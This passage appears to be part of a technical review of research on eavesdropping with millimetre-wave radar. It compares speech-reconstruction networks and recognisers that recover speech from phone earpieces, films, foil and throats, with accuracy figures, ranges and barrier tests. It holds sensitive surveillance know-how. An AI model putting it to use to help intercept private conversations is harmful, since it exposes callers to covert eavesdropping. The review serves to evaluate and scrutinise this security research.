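| HiFi-GAN alone | 0.144 | 2.286 | 1.311 | 0.288 |
| WaveVoiceNet alone | 0.173 | 1.558 | 1.302 | 0.260 |
| DCCTN | 0.080 | 1.318 | 1.547 | 0.172 |
| AP-BWE | 0.065 | 1.472 | 1.174 | 0.165 |
| CDiffuSE | 0.091 | 1.225 | 1.175 | 0.119 |
| DiffWave | 0.058 | 1.083 | 1.230 | 0.106 |

RAD-GAN clearly has the highest overall score, 0.073 above WaveVoiceNet, a network design from 2019. It made radar speech sound much better, and nearly all of its lead comes from this gain in predicted quality (DNSMOS). Estimated intelligibility (ESTOI) rose only slightly, from 0.173 to 0.190.

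Karani and colleagues conclude that better perceived quality does not always bring better intelligibility. They base this on a test in which they started with HiFi-GAN and added RAD-GAN's parts one at a time. That test is weak support, because ESTOI and DNSMOS both rose at every step and only PESQ and a measure of spectral similarity dipped along the way. The comparison between networks is better evidence. HiFi-GAN alone has far higher perceived quality than WaveVoiceNet, as measured by DNSMOS (2.286 against 1.558), but lower intelligibility, as measured by ESTOI (0.144 against 0.173). DCCTN has the highest PESQ in the table but less than half of RAD-GAN's ESTOI.

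The step-by-step test better shows which parts mattered. The extra discriminator and an added spectral error measure together raised the overall score by only 0.002. Training the generator on clean speech with everything above 1 kHz removed, before exposing it to any radar noise, raised the score by 0.022. Adding WaveVoiceNet's cleaned-up spectrogram raised it by another 0.021. As in mmSpeech, better denoising and prior training on the task helped more than a stricter test of realism.

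### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model also generates realistic speech, but without a discriminator. During training, a program adds random noise to clean speech in small steps until little of the speech is left, and the network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To generate speech, the program starts from a very noisy signal, has the network estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats.

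Speech enhancement has to recover the speech that was recorded, so the network also receives the noisy recording as a guide. *Real-Time Streamable Generative Speech Restoration with Flow Matching* (2025) describes a common design in which the training steps go from the clean recording towards the noisy one, adding random noise along the way. Reversing these steps turns the noisy recording into an estimate of the clean one.

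Flow matching is a close relative that drops the random noise from the path. In its simplest form, described by Shetu, Habets and Brendel (2026), in *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement*, the path is a straight line:

point on the path = (1 − t) × clean speech + t × noisy speech

The signal follows a straight line from the noisy recording at t = 1 to the clean one at t = 0. The network learns the direction of travel, which is clean speech minus noisy speech at every point on the line. Following a straight path takes fewer steps than following a curved one.

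A vocoder such as HiFi-GAN produces its output in a single pass, while a diffusion model may need dozens. Shetu and colleagues found that two diffusion systems, running 30 and 50 steps, needed at least 60 to 100 times as much computation as comparable GANs. Diffusion models are steadier to train, however, because no second network is changing the target. They share the GAN's basic limitation of producing a plausible consonant when the recording contains little information about the real one.

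### Why the comparison doesn't settle which family is better

The two diffusion models came last in Karani and colleagues' table, with overall scores of 0.119 and 0.106. On ESTOI alone, however, CDiffuSE did better than two networks that ranked above it overall. The table has only one result per network on one set of recordings, without repeated training runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. Neither model is SGMSE+, which was the first diffusion system to reach state-of-the-art quality in speech enhancement, according to *Real-Time Streamable Generative Speech Restoration with Flow Matching*.

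The amount of training data may matter more than any of this. Shetu and colleagues trained GANs, diffusion models and ordinary error-minimising networks on different amounts of the same noisy microphone recordings. A GAN reached its best performance with 50 hours of speech, the smallest amount they tried, while a diffusion model needed at least 200 hours. The radar contest supplied fewer than 20 hours, so a poor result from a diffusion model there could mean that diffusion is badly suited to radar speech, or only that the model had too little training data.

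Their main results do favour GANs when noise is strong. At signal-to-noise ratios between −7 and −4 dB, the same underlying network improved PESQ by 0.98 when trained with a discriminator, as in a GAN, by 0.90 when trained on error alone, and by 0.74 in a diffusion model. The GAN and the diffusion model differed much less in word error rate at that noise level. A speech recogniser got 89% of the words wrong in the untreated recordings, 42% after the GAN and 43% after the diffusion model. With somewhat weaker noise, between −3 and 0 dB, the word error rate was 26% after the GAN and 39% after the diffusion model.

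These were full-range microphone recordings, so the networks only had to remove noise. Radar speech also needs bandwidth extension, where the network must generate missing sound. Shetu and colleagues suspect that diffusion models may have more to offer in bandwidth extension, but they did not test this.

Other recent work suggests a shift towards diffusion and flow matching. In *StuPASE*, Rong, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced the GAN module of an existing system for ordinary audio with flow matching and reported better quality in strong noise. The University of Hamburg's *6 Papers at ICASSP 2026* describes a flow-matching vocoder with better speech quality than HiFi-GAN, the vocoder in RAD-GAN.

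There is also a diffusion system for radar, *SpDiff* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used the movements of 14 volunteers' vocal cords, lips and faces to guide the model. An existing speech recogniser got only 3.05% of the words wrong in the speech *SpDiff* generated. This figure can't be compared with RAD-GAN's scores, because *SpDiff* is meant for voice control by a willing user, and lip and face movements supply much of the information about consonants that a foil behind glass loses. But it does show that diffusion can work with radar signals.

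Liu and colleagues trained RADARNet, the contest winner, on spectral error without a discriminator, so it belongs to neither family. Its predicted quality on the validation set was 2.607, close to the 2.688 that Karani and colleagues report for RAD-GAN, but the figures come from separate evaluations, so the small gap between them means little. RADARNet's ESTOI was 0.094 above the baseline in its own evaluation, while RAD-GAN's was 0.017 above WaveVoiceNet, the design on which Tan and colleagues based the contest baseline. On these recordings, careful alignment and denoising may have helped more than the choice of generator.

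## Can a speech recogniser turn the signal into a transcript?

A speech recogniser can partly transcribe the signal, but so far only at close range. Researchers at Penn State have built three systems that recognise words from the vibration of a phone's earpiece. The latest, from 2025, got about 60% of the words right with the radar half a metre from the phone, and 2% at three metres.

A transcript may be more useful to an eavesdropper than pleasant audio. Someone looking for a name in ten hours of recordings would have to listen to all ten hours, but could search a transcript in seconds. A recogniser also has an advantage over networks that generate sound, because it can use the rest of the sentence to choose between a "t" and a "p", while those networks rely mainly on the sound nearby.

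### How context makes up for a poor signal

In principle, a recogniser looks for the words with the highest probability given the signal. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on two things:

probability of the words, given the signal ∝ (how well the words fit the signal) × (how likely the words are in that context)

Suppose a sentence begins "She marked the village on the map with a", and the radar signal for the next word fits "tin" slightly better than "pin" or "kin", with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If English speakers would say "pin" there 96% of the time, "tin" 3% and "kin" 1%, multiplying each score by the word's percentage gives 0.288 for "pin", 0.012 for "tin" and 0.003 for "kin". "Pin" has 95% of the total, so the recogniser picks it even though "tin" matched the signal better.

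Usually that is the right choice. But if the speaker did say "tin", the recogniser gets it wrong because the context strongly favours another word. If the sentence is "The last digit of the code is", all ten digits are about equally likely, so context doesn't help the recogniser choose between them.

As the signal gets weaker, it becomes harder to tell which candidate word matches it best, so the recogniser relies more on context to choose. In the extreme case, the transcript contains what people tend to say and has little connection to what the speaker said, which is a form of hallucination.

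Whisper, the OpenAI recogniser in the two later Penn State systems, produces a transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the audio and the text so far. It doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but the effect is similar because it has learned both how words sound and which words tend to follow each other.

### Why recognisers need adapting to radar audio

Whisper was trained on ordinary recordings, in which an "s" comes with a burst of high-frequency energy, so it is reasonable to infer from a missing burst that nobody said "s". Radar audio nearly always lacks the burst, so the same inference is often wrong. *mmWave-Whisper* (Basak, Padarthi and Gowda, 2025) describes earpiece audio that cuts off at around 1.5 kHz and has a signal-to-noise ratio below 5 dB, far from what conventional recognisers require.

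Adapting a recogniser means continuing its training on degraded audio paired with correct transcripts. It can then learn to do without the missing high frequencies and rely on what survives, such as vowels and syllable rhythm. The Penn State researchers did most of this training on simulated radar audio and finished with a small number of real recordings.

mmWave-Whisper left Whisper's original parameters (the internal numbers set by training) unchanged and trained a small addition, about 1% of the model's size. This is a sensible precaution with so few real examples, since retraining the whole model could damage the knowledge of English it had gained from far more speech.

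The best evidence that real recordings matter comes from the earlier system, mmSpy, whose network chose among ten words. Trained only on simulated radar audio, it was right about 30% of the time. Basak and Gowda then trained it further on real recordings, about a twentieth as many as the simulated ones, and its accuracy rose to between 58% and 69%, depending on the phone and the word list. They recorded the same phone models they tested, so part of the gain may come from learning how those models vibrate. mmWave-Whisper has no published score without adaptation, so it isn't clear how much adaptation contributes to its performance.

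### mmSpy: choosing among ten words

In 2022 Basak and Gowda set mmSpy two tasks. In one, it had to identify which digit from zero to nine a voice had spoken. In the other, it had to pick one of ten command words, such as "stop", "left" and "yes". An app played existing recordings through the earpiece, each about a second long or shorter, on two phone models, a Google Pixel 4a and a Samsung Galaxy S20. The radar was 1 to 6 feet away. These are some of the results with the 77 GHz radar:

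| Phone and word list | 1 ft (30 cm) | 3 ft (90 cm) | 6 ft (1.8 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S20, digits | 83.3% | 65.1% | 48.0% |
| Pixel 4a, digits | 80.1% | 66.3% | 46.6% |
| Galaxy S20, command words | 69.4% | 60.7% | 44.6% |

The often-quoted 83% is the score for digits on one phone at 30 cm. Basak and Gowda attribute the lower scores for command words mainly to quieter recordings.

Picking one of the ten digits at random would be right 10% of the time, whereas mmSpy was right 83% of the time at 30 cm and 48% at 1.8 m. Subtracting the 10 points expected from chance and dividing by the remaining 90 gives adjusted scores of 81% and 42%. So the radar still picked up useful information at 1.8 m, though less than the raw score suggests.

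Digits are also an unusually easy vocabulary to recognise from radar, because vowels come through better than consonants and nearly every English digit has a different vowel. "Five" and "nine" share one, and "two" and "three" differ mainly at frequencies where the radar is weak, but the rest should be fairly distinct even without their consonants.

Basak and Gowda suggest that an eavesdropper could steal card numbers and one-time passwords. These are useful only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, the chance of getting a whole number right is the accuracy for one digit multiplied by itself once for each digit:

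- six-digit password at 83% accuracy: 0.83⁶ ≈ 33%
- sixteen-digit card number at 83% accuracy: 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 5%
- six-digit password at 48% accuracy: 0.48⁶ ≈ 1%

A one-in-three chance of recovering a password is a serious leak, but the attack requires a radar 30 cm from the phone. The test clips also contained only one digit each. Someone reading a number aloud runs the digits together, which makes it harder to tell where each one starts.

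Two other features of the test probably made it easier than a real call. First, the phone was on a tripod. When a person held it instead, at 3 feet, accuracy on the Galaxy S20 fell from 65.1% to 58.8% for digits and from 60.7% to 52.7% for command words. The system could not handle someone walking about. Second, although no recording appeared in both training and test, the network had been trained on simulated versions of all 60 voices in the digit test, whereas an eavesdropper would often face an unfamiliar voice.

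### mmWave-Whisper: full sentences

In mmWave-Whisper, Basak and colleagues tested on speakers and sentences that had not appeared in training. They replaced the short word list with passages of up to 27 seconds from LibriSpeech, a large collection of audiobook readings. They played 1,042 of these passages on a Galaxy S20, with the radar between 25 and 125 cm away.

Overall, mmWave-Whisper reached a word accuracy of 44.74%. The scores of the sample transcripts in the paper show that this is 100% minus the word error rate, so inserted words count against it. These are four of the samples:

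| What the reader said | What mmWave-Whisper returned | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| you haven't seen any of them no sir | you haven't seen any of them no she | 89% |
| he had broken into her courtyard | he had broken into the straight line | 50% |
| oh say that's different observed Markham altering his demeanor | oh sir what's different observed Joseph arching and beneath it | 30% |
| his constancy to her was now rewarded | her consciousness of her was now in order | 29% |

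Most of the wrong words are ordinary English, and some fit their sentences well. Someone who read only "he had broken into the straight line" might find it odd, but could not tell that the first four words were right and the last three wrong. The recogniser transcribed the name "Markham" as "Joseph", an error that could point an investigator to the wrong person.

Character accuracy was higher, at 62.52%, because a wrong word often shares letters with the right one. A reader who knew the subject of the conversation might guess that "consciousness" should be "constancy".

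Unlike mmSpy, mmWave-Whisper showed no strong link between distance and accuracy. Basak and colleagues suggested several reasons. Audiobook readings vary more in loudness than lists of digits, which could obscure the effect of distance. Whisper is also a much more powerful model than the one in mmSpy, and the whole system may be insensitive to changes in signal strength over such a short range. The researchers called the result promising and planned tests at 5 to 8 metres.

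### WirelessTap: accuracy falls with distance

In *Wireless-Tap*, Basak and Gowda (2025) again adapted Whisper with simulated and real radar audio. They tested it on full sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, this time on several phone models and at up to 300 cm. Word accuracy fell gradually with distance, from a best of 59.25% at 50 cm to 2% at 300 cm. They also ran a user study in which the target held the phone to their ear.

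The 60% accuracy and the three-metre range therefore belong to different measurements. At three metres WirelessTap was barely working, if at all, so that distance is better read as the point at which the attack had failed than as its working range. A program that received no signal and returned the single word "the" for every sentence would get one word right and miss 19 on a 20-word sentence containing "the", a word accuracy of 5%. If WirelessTap's score is calculated in the same way as mmWave-Whisper's, its 2% at three metres is no better than that.

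Press reports have often paired the accuracy of about 60%, which was measured at 50 cm, with the maximum range of three metres. i-HLS's *Radar-Based Eavesdropping* describes a radar roughly three metres from the phone and a result of about 60%, and IndustryTap's *New Research Shows Radar Can Listen to Your Phone Without You Knowing* (2025) gives around 60% at distances of up to three metres. heise online's *Treacherous vibrations* gives 60% without a distance and puts the range at 6 metres, which is twice the real figure and possibly a confusion with mmSpy's 6 feet. New Atlas' *Radar can eavesdrop on your phone just by picking up internal vibrations* correctly reports nearly 60% at 50 cm and lower accuracy further away.

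WirelessTap's 59.25% isn't directly comparable with mmWave-Whisper's 44.74%, because the first is the best result at a single distance and the second is an average over distances from 25 to 125 cm. According to Penn State's list of the group's papers, which runs into 2026, WirelessTap is the group's most recent work on radar eavesdropping.

### Why 83% and 60% can't be compared

mmSpy's 83% and WirelessTap's 60% measure different tasks, so the lower figure doesn't show a step backwards. mmSpy had a closed vocabulary, meaning that it picked each answer from a known list of ten words. WirelessTap and mmWave-Whisper had an open vocabulary, in which any of thousands of words could come next. A random guess would be right one time in ten on mmSpy's list, but only one time in ten thousand among 10,000 equally likely words.

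The larger vocabulary also contains far more words that sound alike. With a list of digits, a recogniser may be likely to confuse "five" only with "nine", but in open speech it must also distinguish "five" from "fire", "fine", "hive", "life" and many other words.

The scoring differs too. mmSpy received one word at a time and gave one answer for each, so it could not miss a word or add one. A system that transcribes sentences has to work out where each word begins, and missed or added words lower its score. But it can also use context to identify words, which a test with isolated digits doesn't allow. There is no formula for converting one score into the other.

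mmSpy's 83% accuracy also means less outside the laboratory because the system chooses from a closed list of ten words. If the caller said "lunch", it would still return one of those ten. The figure applies only when the eavesdropper already knows the caller is saying a digit, for example because the person holding the phone has just asked for a code. WirelessTap's lower score is more worrying for ordinary conversation, at least at half a metre.

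### What a partial transcript could reveal

Basak and colleagues argue that in a security study the leak matters more than the accuracy, and that any intelligible words are a significant threat. They compare their system with lip reading, citing figures that even skilled deaf lip readers identify only 30 to 40% of spoken words, yet can hold a conversation by inferring the rest. A transcript with a similar share of correct words might therefore reveal a lot to someone who knows the context.

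The comparison with lip reading is reasonable up to a point. A few correct words can reveal the subject of a call, which may itself be sensitive if the caller is a doctor or a lawyer. But a lip reader can see the speaker's expression, ask them to repeat something, and often tell which words they missed. A reader of a radar transcript has only the text, in which the wrong words look like the right ones. Basak and colleagues did not test how much of the meaning readers could recover from their transcripts, so the comparison is an analogy rather than a finding.

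Word accuracy also gives every word equal weight. In the courtyard example, mmWave-Whisper got four of the reader's six words right but missed the location. In a transcript that is 60% accurate, the errors could fall mainly on the names and amounts an eavesdropper would care about, or on small words like "of" and "was".

For now, a person has to put the intercepted text into context and correct it where necessary, as heise online also notes. This person would need to know enough about the caller to recognise an implausible word, and would still have trouble spotting a wrong word that was plausible. New Atlas quotes Suryoday Basak, the lead researcher on all three systems, as saying that the attack is "technically feasible under certain conditions".

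Some of that interpretation may move into the software. Basak and colleagues propose telling the recogniser about the conversation in advance, so that it favours words that suit the topic. *EchoLLM*, an attack on headphones that transmit sound through bone, takes a similar approach, combining a context-aware design with a language model. Context should help with words that are unclear in the signal, but it also makes the recogniser more likely to produce the expected word whether or not anyone said it. For example, an eavesdropper who expects to hear about a merger, and prompts the recogniser accordingly, is more likely to find one in the transcript.

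## How well does it work in published tests?

Researchers testing the earpiece systems counted how many words a speech recogniser got right. Most other teams have measured how closely the recovered sound matches the original, usually with a loudspeaker as the source. Their results range from speech that listeners rated as good to speech barely better than noise, and their tests differ a great deal.

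### The strongest result

In 2025 Han and colleagues played 2,400 audiobook clips by 47 readers through a loudspeaker and aimed a radar at a thin film they had placed near it in advance. Their system, mmSpeech, turned the film's vibration back into speech and raised STOI from 0.43 for the raw signal to 0.80.

Twenty volunteers rated 50 of the reconstructed clips without knowing that a radar had recorded them. The average rating was 4.14 out of 5, and individual clips averaged between 3.2 and 4.9. Men's voices scored slightly higher than women's (4.22 against 4.06), as expected from a method that loses high frequencies.

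These ratings show how good the clips sounded, not how many words the volunteers understood. To count words, Han and colleagues used a speech recogniser called SenseVoice:

| Audio | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| Raw radar signal | 86.8% | 65.2% |
| After reconstruction | 69.9% | 47.7% |
| After reconstruction, with an adapted recogniser | 34.2% | 19.0% |

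An ordinary recogniser therefore made about seven errors for every ten words in speech that listeners had rated as good. Han and colleagues attribute this to acoustic differences between reconstructed and real speech that don't affect the meaning. The last row of the table gives some support for this explanation. They retrained only the part of the recogniser that analyses sound, not the part that composes the text, and halved the error rate. The reconstructed audio must therefore have contained a good deal of information about the words, beyond what the ordinary recogniser could use.

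About two thirds of the total improvement came from adapting the recogniser and one third from reconstructing the speech. Han and colleagues don't give a result for a recogniser adapted to the raw radar signal, similar to the one the Penn State researchers built for phone calls, so it is unclear how much the reconstruction improves a transcript.

An error rate of 34.2% is about one mistake for every three words. This is lower than the 55% Basak and colleagues reported for mmWave-Whisper and the roughly 41% WirelessTap achieved at half a metre, but those systems picked up speech from a phone's earpiece, which is much quieter than a loudspeaker.

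When Han and colleagues retrained mmSpeech with one part missing at a time, the denoising module mattered far more than the discriminator or the simulated training data, as described earlier. Removing individual training errors showed a similar pattern. Removing the error that compares the denoised spectrogram with the clean one lowered STOI to 0.76, and removing the equivalent error for the finished speech lowered it to 0.77, while removing the error that rewards realistic sound lowered it only to 0.79. So most of the measured intelligibility came from the parts that keep the output close to the original recording. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so a difference of 0.01 may be chance.

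### Unfamiliar voices

The listener ratings and word error rates for mmSpeech are all for readers whose voices were in its training data. The test clips were new, but training on many clips of a voice gives a network an advantage with that voice, and in earlier systems that advantage was very large.

In *Privacy Leakage via Speech-induced Vibrations on Room Objects through Remote Sensing* (2023), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tried to recognise spoken digits from the vibration of objects such as paper bags. They used recordings of 40 people and the live voices of ten more. The system identified 88 to 98% of the digits when trained on labelled recordings of the victim, and 64 to 86% without those labels. With a wall in the way, it identified 58 to 74% without the labels.

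A year later, *VibSpeech* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reduced what an eavesdropper needed to a two-to-four-second sample of the target's voice. Its radar signal was useful only below about 500 Hz and carried little information about the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat, which determines most of the higher frequencies. VibSpeech took that information from the voice sample instead.

The researchers scored the result by mel-cepstral distortion, where lower is better. They treat anything under 8 as good, as do Han and colleagues. The raw signal scored 11.5 and VibSpeech's output 3.9. When the researchers replaced the voice sample with random noise, the score rose to 9.7. In another test, they reconstructed one man's speech and got 3.3 with a sample of his own voice, 9.1 with another man's and 10.2 with a woman's. An eavesdropper using VibSpeech would have to know who was talking and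 already have a recording of that person.

The same paper shows that a network can seem to work if it is tested only on the speakers it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 20 of their 40 readers. It scored 5.7 on new clips by those readers but 10.3 on clips by the other 20, which was hardly better than using no network.

mmSpeech did far better on this kind of test. Han and colleagues trained a version on 36 readers and tested it on seven others. STOI stayed at 0.80, and distortion rose only from 5.18 to 5.93. They compare their results with VibSpeech's 9.7 without a voice sample and conclude that mmSpeech is much better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because VibSpeech worked from a loudspeaker behind soundproof glass and tried to restore frequencies up to 8 kHz, while mmSpeech had a responsive film with nothing in the way and stopped at 4 kHz. Still, mmSpeech's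 small loss on new voices suggests that an eavesdropper may no longer need a sample of the target's voice, at least when the signal is good.

The test used only seven new readers, and their recordings came through the same loudspeaker, onto the same film, as those in the training data. It shows that mmSpeech can cope with a new voice, but not whether it could also handle a new surface and room at the same time. Han and colleagues give no word error rate for the seven readers, and it could well be higher than 34.2%.

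### Barriers, distance, angle and volume

Han and colleagues describe mmSpeech as working through walls. The barriers they tested were glass, an acrylic plate and cardboard:

| Barrier | STOI | Mel-cepstral distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 5.18 |
| Cardboard | 0.76 | 6.16 |
| Glass | 0.69 | 7.62 |
| Acrylic | 0.64 | 9.00 |

Acrylic pushed the distortion past the threshold of 8, and glass brought it close to 8. Han and colleagues call the speech behind glass intelligible, but their listener ratings and word error rates come from the main test, which had no barrier. Wang and colleagues tested VibSpeech through a wider range of materials, including thin wood and two centimetres of plasterboard, and found only modest losses. Neither team tested brick or concrete, so "through walls" here means through light partitions and windows. Han and colleagues say that heavy or absorbent walls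 may defeat the method.

Distance had less effect on mmSpeech than the earpiece studies might suggest. Its output was about as good with the radar three metres from the film as at half a metre, and slightly worse at 4.5 metres. The paper's figures for 4.5 metres are jumbled, however, and include a STOI of 6.62 on a scale that ends at 1. WirelessTap had almost completely failed at three metres, probably because the body of a phone in a call vibrates much less than a film beside a loudspeaker. Moving the sound source further from the film would also weaken the vibration, but Han and colleagues varied only the distance from the radar to the film.

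The angle mattered more. Quality stayed good at angles up to 30 degrees off the direct line but fell sharply beyond that, with a distortion of 10.1 at 45 degrees.

Volume may be the most important limit when the target is ordinary conversation. The main tests used speech at 75 dB. At 65 dB the output was little worse, but at 55 dB the distortion rose from 6.60 to 8.83. The film moves a tenth as far at 55 dB as at 75 dB. Ordinary conversation is around 62 dB near the talker, between the 55 and 65 dB tests, and would be fainter when it reached an object across the room.

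### What happened when everyone had the same data

Each of these teams made its own recordings and chose its own test. In the 2026 RASE challenge, run by Tan and colleagues, every contestant trained on the same through-glass recordings of audiobook speech and took the same test. The test speech came from a different collection. The organisers kept it secret, ran the test on their own server and allowed each team only three attempts, so a team could hardly tune its system to the test, even by accident.

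RADARNet won with an ESTOI of 0.248, compared with 0.166 for the organisers' baseline. The runner-up had the highest ESTOI, at 0.262. These improvements are small, and even the best score is low.

Liu and colleagues report that their system, RADARNet, scored 0.247 on validation recordings, which came from the same audiobook collection as the training data, and 0.248 on the secret test. The baseline improved slightly, from 0.153 to 0.166. Both systems did poorly even on the familiar material, so differences between the training speech and the secret test speech don't explain the low scores.

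The contest's rules limited what teams could achieve. They could train their networks only on the supplied recordings, and could not use pretrained models or artificially varied copies of the recordings. A real eavesdropper could start with a large model already trained on many thousands of hours of speech.

It is hard to judge how much the rules worsened the contestants' results. They would have barred mmSpeech's training on simulated radar signals, but mmSpeech performed almost as well without it. Its signal was much better, though, and prior knowledge of speech should help more when the signal is poor. RAD-GAN, which Karani and colleagues built for the contest recordings, gained more from prior training, but that training used only the contest's own clean speech, and RAD-GAN's ESTOI was still only 0.190. The rules also excluded adapting a pretrained recogniser, the step that reduced mmSpeech's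 word error rate the most. Since the organisers didn't measure word recognition, nobody knows how accurately such a recogniser would transcribe RADARNet's output.

### Radar aimed at the throat

The least encouraging results come from live speakers. For RadarVox, Xu and colleagues recorded 19 people reading sentences aloud, with a microphone and with a radar that measured the vibration of the throat. They then tested several existing networks, keeping the people in the training and test data separate. These are the STOI scores for a single person speaking:

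| Input and processing | STOI |
|---|---|
| Noisy microphone, unprocessed | 0.598 |
| Noisy microphone, best network | 0.726 |
| Microphone and radar together, best network | 0.727 |
| Radar alone, unprocessed | 0.097 |
| Radar alone, WaveEar's network | 0.125 |
| Radar alone, RadioMic's network | 0.037 |

One of the two radar-only networks barely improved on the raw signal, and the other made it worse. Xu and colleagues describe the output of both as far from intelligible. They say this is mainly because the throat's movement carries so little of the speech. They recommend using radar to supplement a microphone, although it added almost nothing to the microphone when there was a single speaker.

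This is strong evidence against the two networks, WaveEar (2019) and RadioMic (2021), but weaker evidence against radar in general. RadioMic's network was originally trained to restore sound from objects rather than throats, and Xu and colleagues did not test anything as recent as mmSpeech or RADARNet. They were interested in combining radar with a microphone, so they had little reason to get the best possible results from radar alone.

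The paper's STOI scores and word error rates also seem inconsistent. In a separate test with a loudspeaker, it reports a STOI of only 0.104 but a word error rate of 41%, which would be a good result for radar. Another radar setting in the same comparison had a higher STOI, 0.169, and a word error rate of 100%. A timing mismatch could explain part of this, because STOI falls if one recording runs slightly late, whereas a delay makes no difference to a recogniser. If the throat recordings had the same problem, their STOI scores would understate how intelligible they were. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy or give word error rates for the radar-only throat speech, which might help resolve it.

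### Telling speakers apart

A meeting transcript is much more useful if it shows who said what. In *Who Speaks What from Afar*, Wang and colleagues (a different team from VibSpeech's) tried to identify this using a radar outside a soundproof room, aimed through a double-pane window. They report a success rate of 0.99 with live speakers.

The method uses several objects on a table. Speech from one seat shakes the nearest object most and the others less, so a person in another seat produces a different pattern. The program groups stretches of speech by these patterns and needs no prior information about anyone's voice. In one example with two speakers, the patterns from one person saying different numbers had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is identical, while those from two people in different places saying the same numbers had a similarity of only 0.61.

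For the live test, three volunteers sat at a table and said the digits from zero to nine, 20 times each. The program assigned 99% of the samples to the right person, whichever volunteers took part. This is a strong result for a small group, since guessing would be right about a third of the time.

However, the program mostly identifies speakers by where they sit. In the main tests, the researchers simulated different speakers by moving a single loudspeaker between up to five positions. The program could tell the positions apart more than 90% of the time in most arrangements, but it was less reliable with five positions close together. If two people changed places during a meeting, it would probably attribute each person's words to the other. For the attack scenario, the researchers also assumed that people take turns to speak.

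There is much less evidence on whether the method can recover what people said. Wang and colleagues trained a small network to recognise the ten digits. In a test using digits played through a loudspeaker, it was right 85% of the time, or 83% after allowing for lucky guesses. For live volunteers, the paper reports how strong the signal was relative to the noise, but not how accurately digits were recognised, and it includes no test with sentences. The improvement in signal quality also shrank with distance and was negligible for some objects beyond 2.5 metres.

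The paper's title describes eavesdropping on in-person conversations using everyday objects, but no test combined live voices with ordinary household objects. Live volunteers spoke near sheets of tinfoil, while a separate test used a loudspeaker with the paper bags and cardboard box. Both tests went well.

### Why the results differ so much

The main tests have little in common apart from the radar:

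| Test | Source and surface | What it said | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| mmSpeech | Loudspeaker, nearby film | Audiobook sentences | STOI 0.80; word error rate 34.2% |
| VibSpeech | Mostly loudspeakers, measured directly | Audiobook sentences | Distortion 3.9 with a voice sample, 9.7 without |
| RASE winner | Loudspeaker or foil, through glass | Sentences from a secret collection | ESTOI 0.248 |
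| *Who Speaks What from Afar* | Loudspeaker, tinfoil | Ten digits | 85% correct |
| RadarVox, radar alone | Live throats | Read sentences | STOI 0.125 |

The spread in results probably comes more from differences in signal quality than from the networks. mmSpeech's raw signal already had a STOI of 0.43, more than three times that of the best radar-only output in RadarVox. A steady film close to a loudspeaker vibrates strongly and over a fairly wide range of frequencies, whereas a throat gives a fainter and less complete signal.

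The type of surface doesn't fully explain the difference in results. mmSpeech reached a STOI of 0.77 with tinfoil in place of its usual film, whereas the RASE contestants struggled with foil. The contest recordings were made through glass and may have been noisier for other reasons too, but the two papers don't measure these in the same terms.

The amount of real training data doesn't explain the gap either. Han and colleagues had about 1,900 real training clips, while the RASE teams had more than 10,000. A few recordings of a strong signal may be more useful for training than many extra recordings of a weak one.

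Some of the apparent gap between mmSpeech and RADARNet comes from using different scores. mmSpeech's 0.80 is a STOI, while RADARNet's 0.248 is an ESTOI, which is usually lower for the same audio. mmSpeech has no published ESTOI, and RADARNet has no published STOI or word error rate, so the two can't be compared directly on any of these measures. Still, RADARNet's low quality scores (a PESQ of 1.54 on a scale from about 1 to 4.5) suggest that a large difference would remain.

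The choice of test speech also affects the results. Digit tests, like mmSpy's, have only ten possible answers. Several of the sentence tests use LibriSpeech, whose readers speak clearly and in complete sentences, and a pretrained recogniser may have been trained on the same books. Only the RASE organisers hid the source of their test speech. Running mmSpeech on the contest recordings, or RADARNet on the mmSpeech ones, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the method, but neither team has published such a test.

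### What has been shown for live conversation

None of these tests recorded people talking freely. The live speakers all said digits, single words or prepared sentences.

Even these simple tasks gave mixed results. In a VibSpeech test, one man read aloud near a sheet of tinfoil at about 72 dB, louder than ordinary conversation. The recovered speech had a distortion of 7.3, the worst of all the sources the team compared. In *Broadband tunable microwave photonic radar for simultaneous detection* (2025), eight volunteers said isolated words, 25 times each. The average PESQ for each word was above 1.7. The radar recovered the voice's basic pitch and first overtone but did poorly on higher overtones.

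Unscripted conversation would be harder because people lower their voices, turn their heads, leave sentences unfinished and talk over one another. *RadEar* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports separating two people who spoke at once, but only with a purpose-built tag planted in the room. A talker's throat would move, which is a further problem. The target in the VibSpeech tests was a loudspeaker that stayed still, and someone pacing near it raised the distortion only from 5.1 to 5.2.

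The evidence is more direct for online meetings, where a loudspeaker plays the remote participants' voices. mmSpeech was built to imitate this situation, and its results suggest that an eavesdropper could recover much of what the remote participants say if a responsive surface is already in place and the sound is loud enough. The people in the room speak at ordinary volume and are usually further from any such surface, and no published result shows how much of their speech mmSpeech would recover.

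## How much of the recovered speech was measured, and how much was guessed?

In the output of RADARNet and RAD-GAN, everything above 1 kHz is predicted. Below 1 kHz, the output mixes measurement and prediction, because the denoising network also relies on what it learned about speech in training. Words are harder to divide into measured and predicted parts, since a single word can depend on both frequency ranges.

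### Why processing can't add information

Information theory sets a firm limit, known as the data-processing inequality. Information here means how far one thing narrows down the possibilities for another. Engineers count it in bits, and it takes one bit to settle which of two equally likely words someone said. The inequality is:

information about the words in the output ≤ information about the words in the radar signal

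It holds for a network of any size, as long as the radar signal is the network's only source of information about this particular conversation. Training data doesn't count, because it would be the same whatever the person had said.

If "five" and "nine" produced exactly the same radar signal, a network could not distinguish them. It might produce a clear "nine" every time, but it would be right only half the time if the two words were equally likely.

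Processing can still improve a transcript that falls short of the best one the inequality allows. mmSpeech and its adapted recogniser more than halved the word error rate, because the raw signal contained information that an ordinary recogniser couldn't use. Han and colleagues don't estimate how good that best transcript would be, so their results don't show how close mmSpeech came to it.

### Why a guess is often right

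The usual reply is that speech is highly redundant. Its sounds, words and grammar constrain one another, so a listener who misses a piece can often work it out from the rest. A network that has learned these constraints can do the same.

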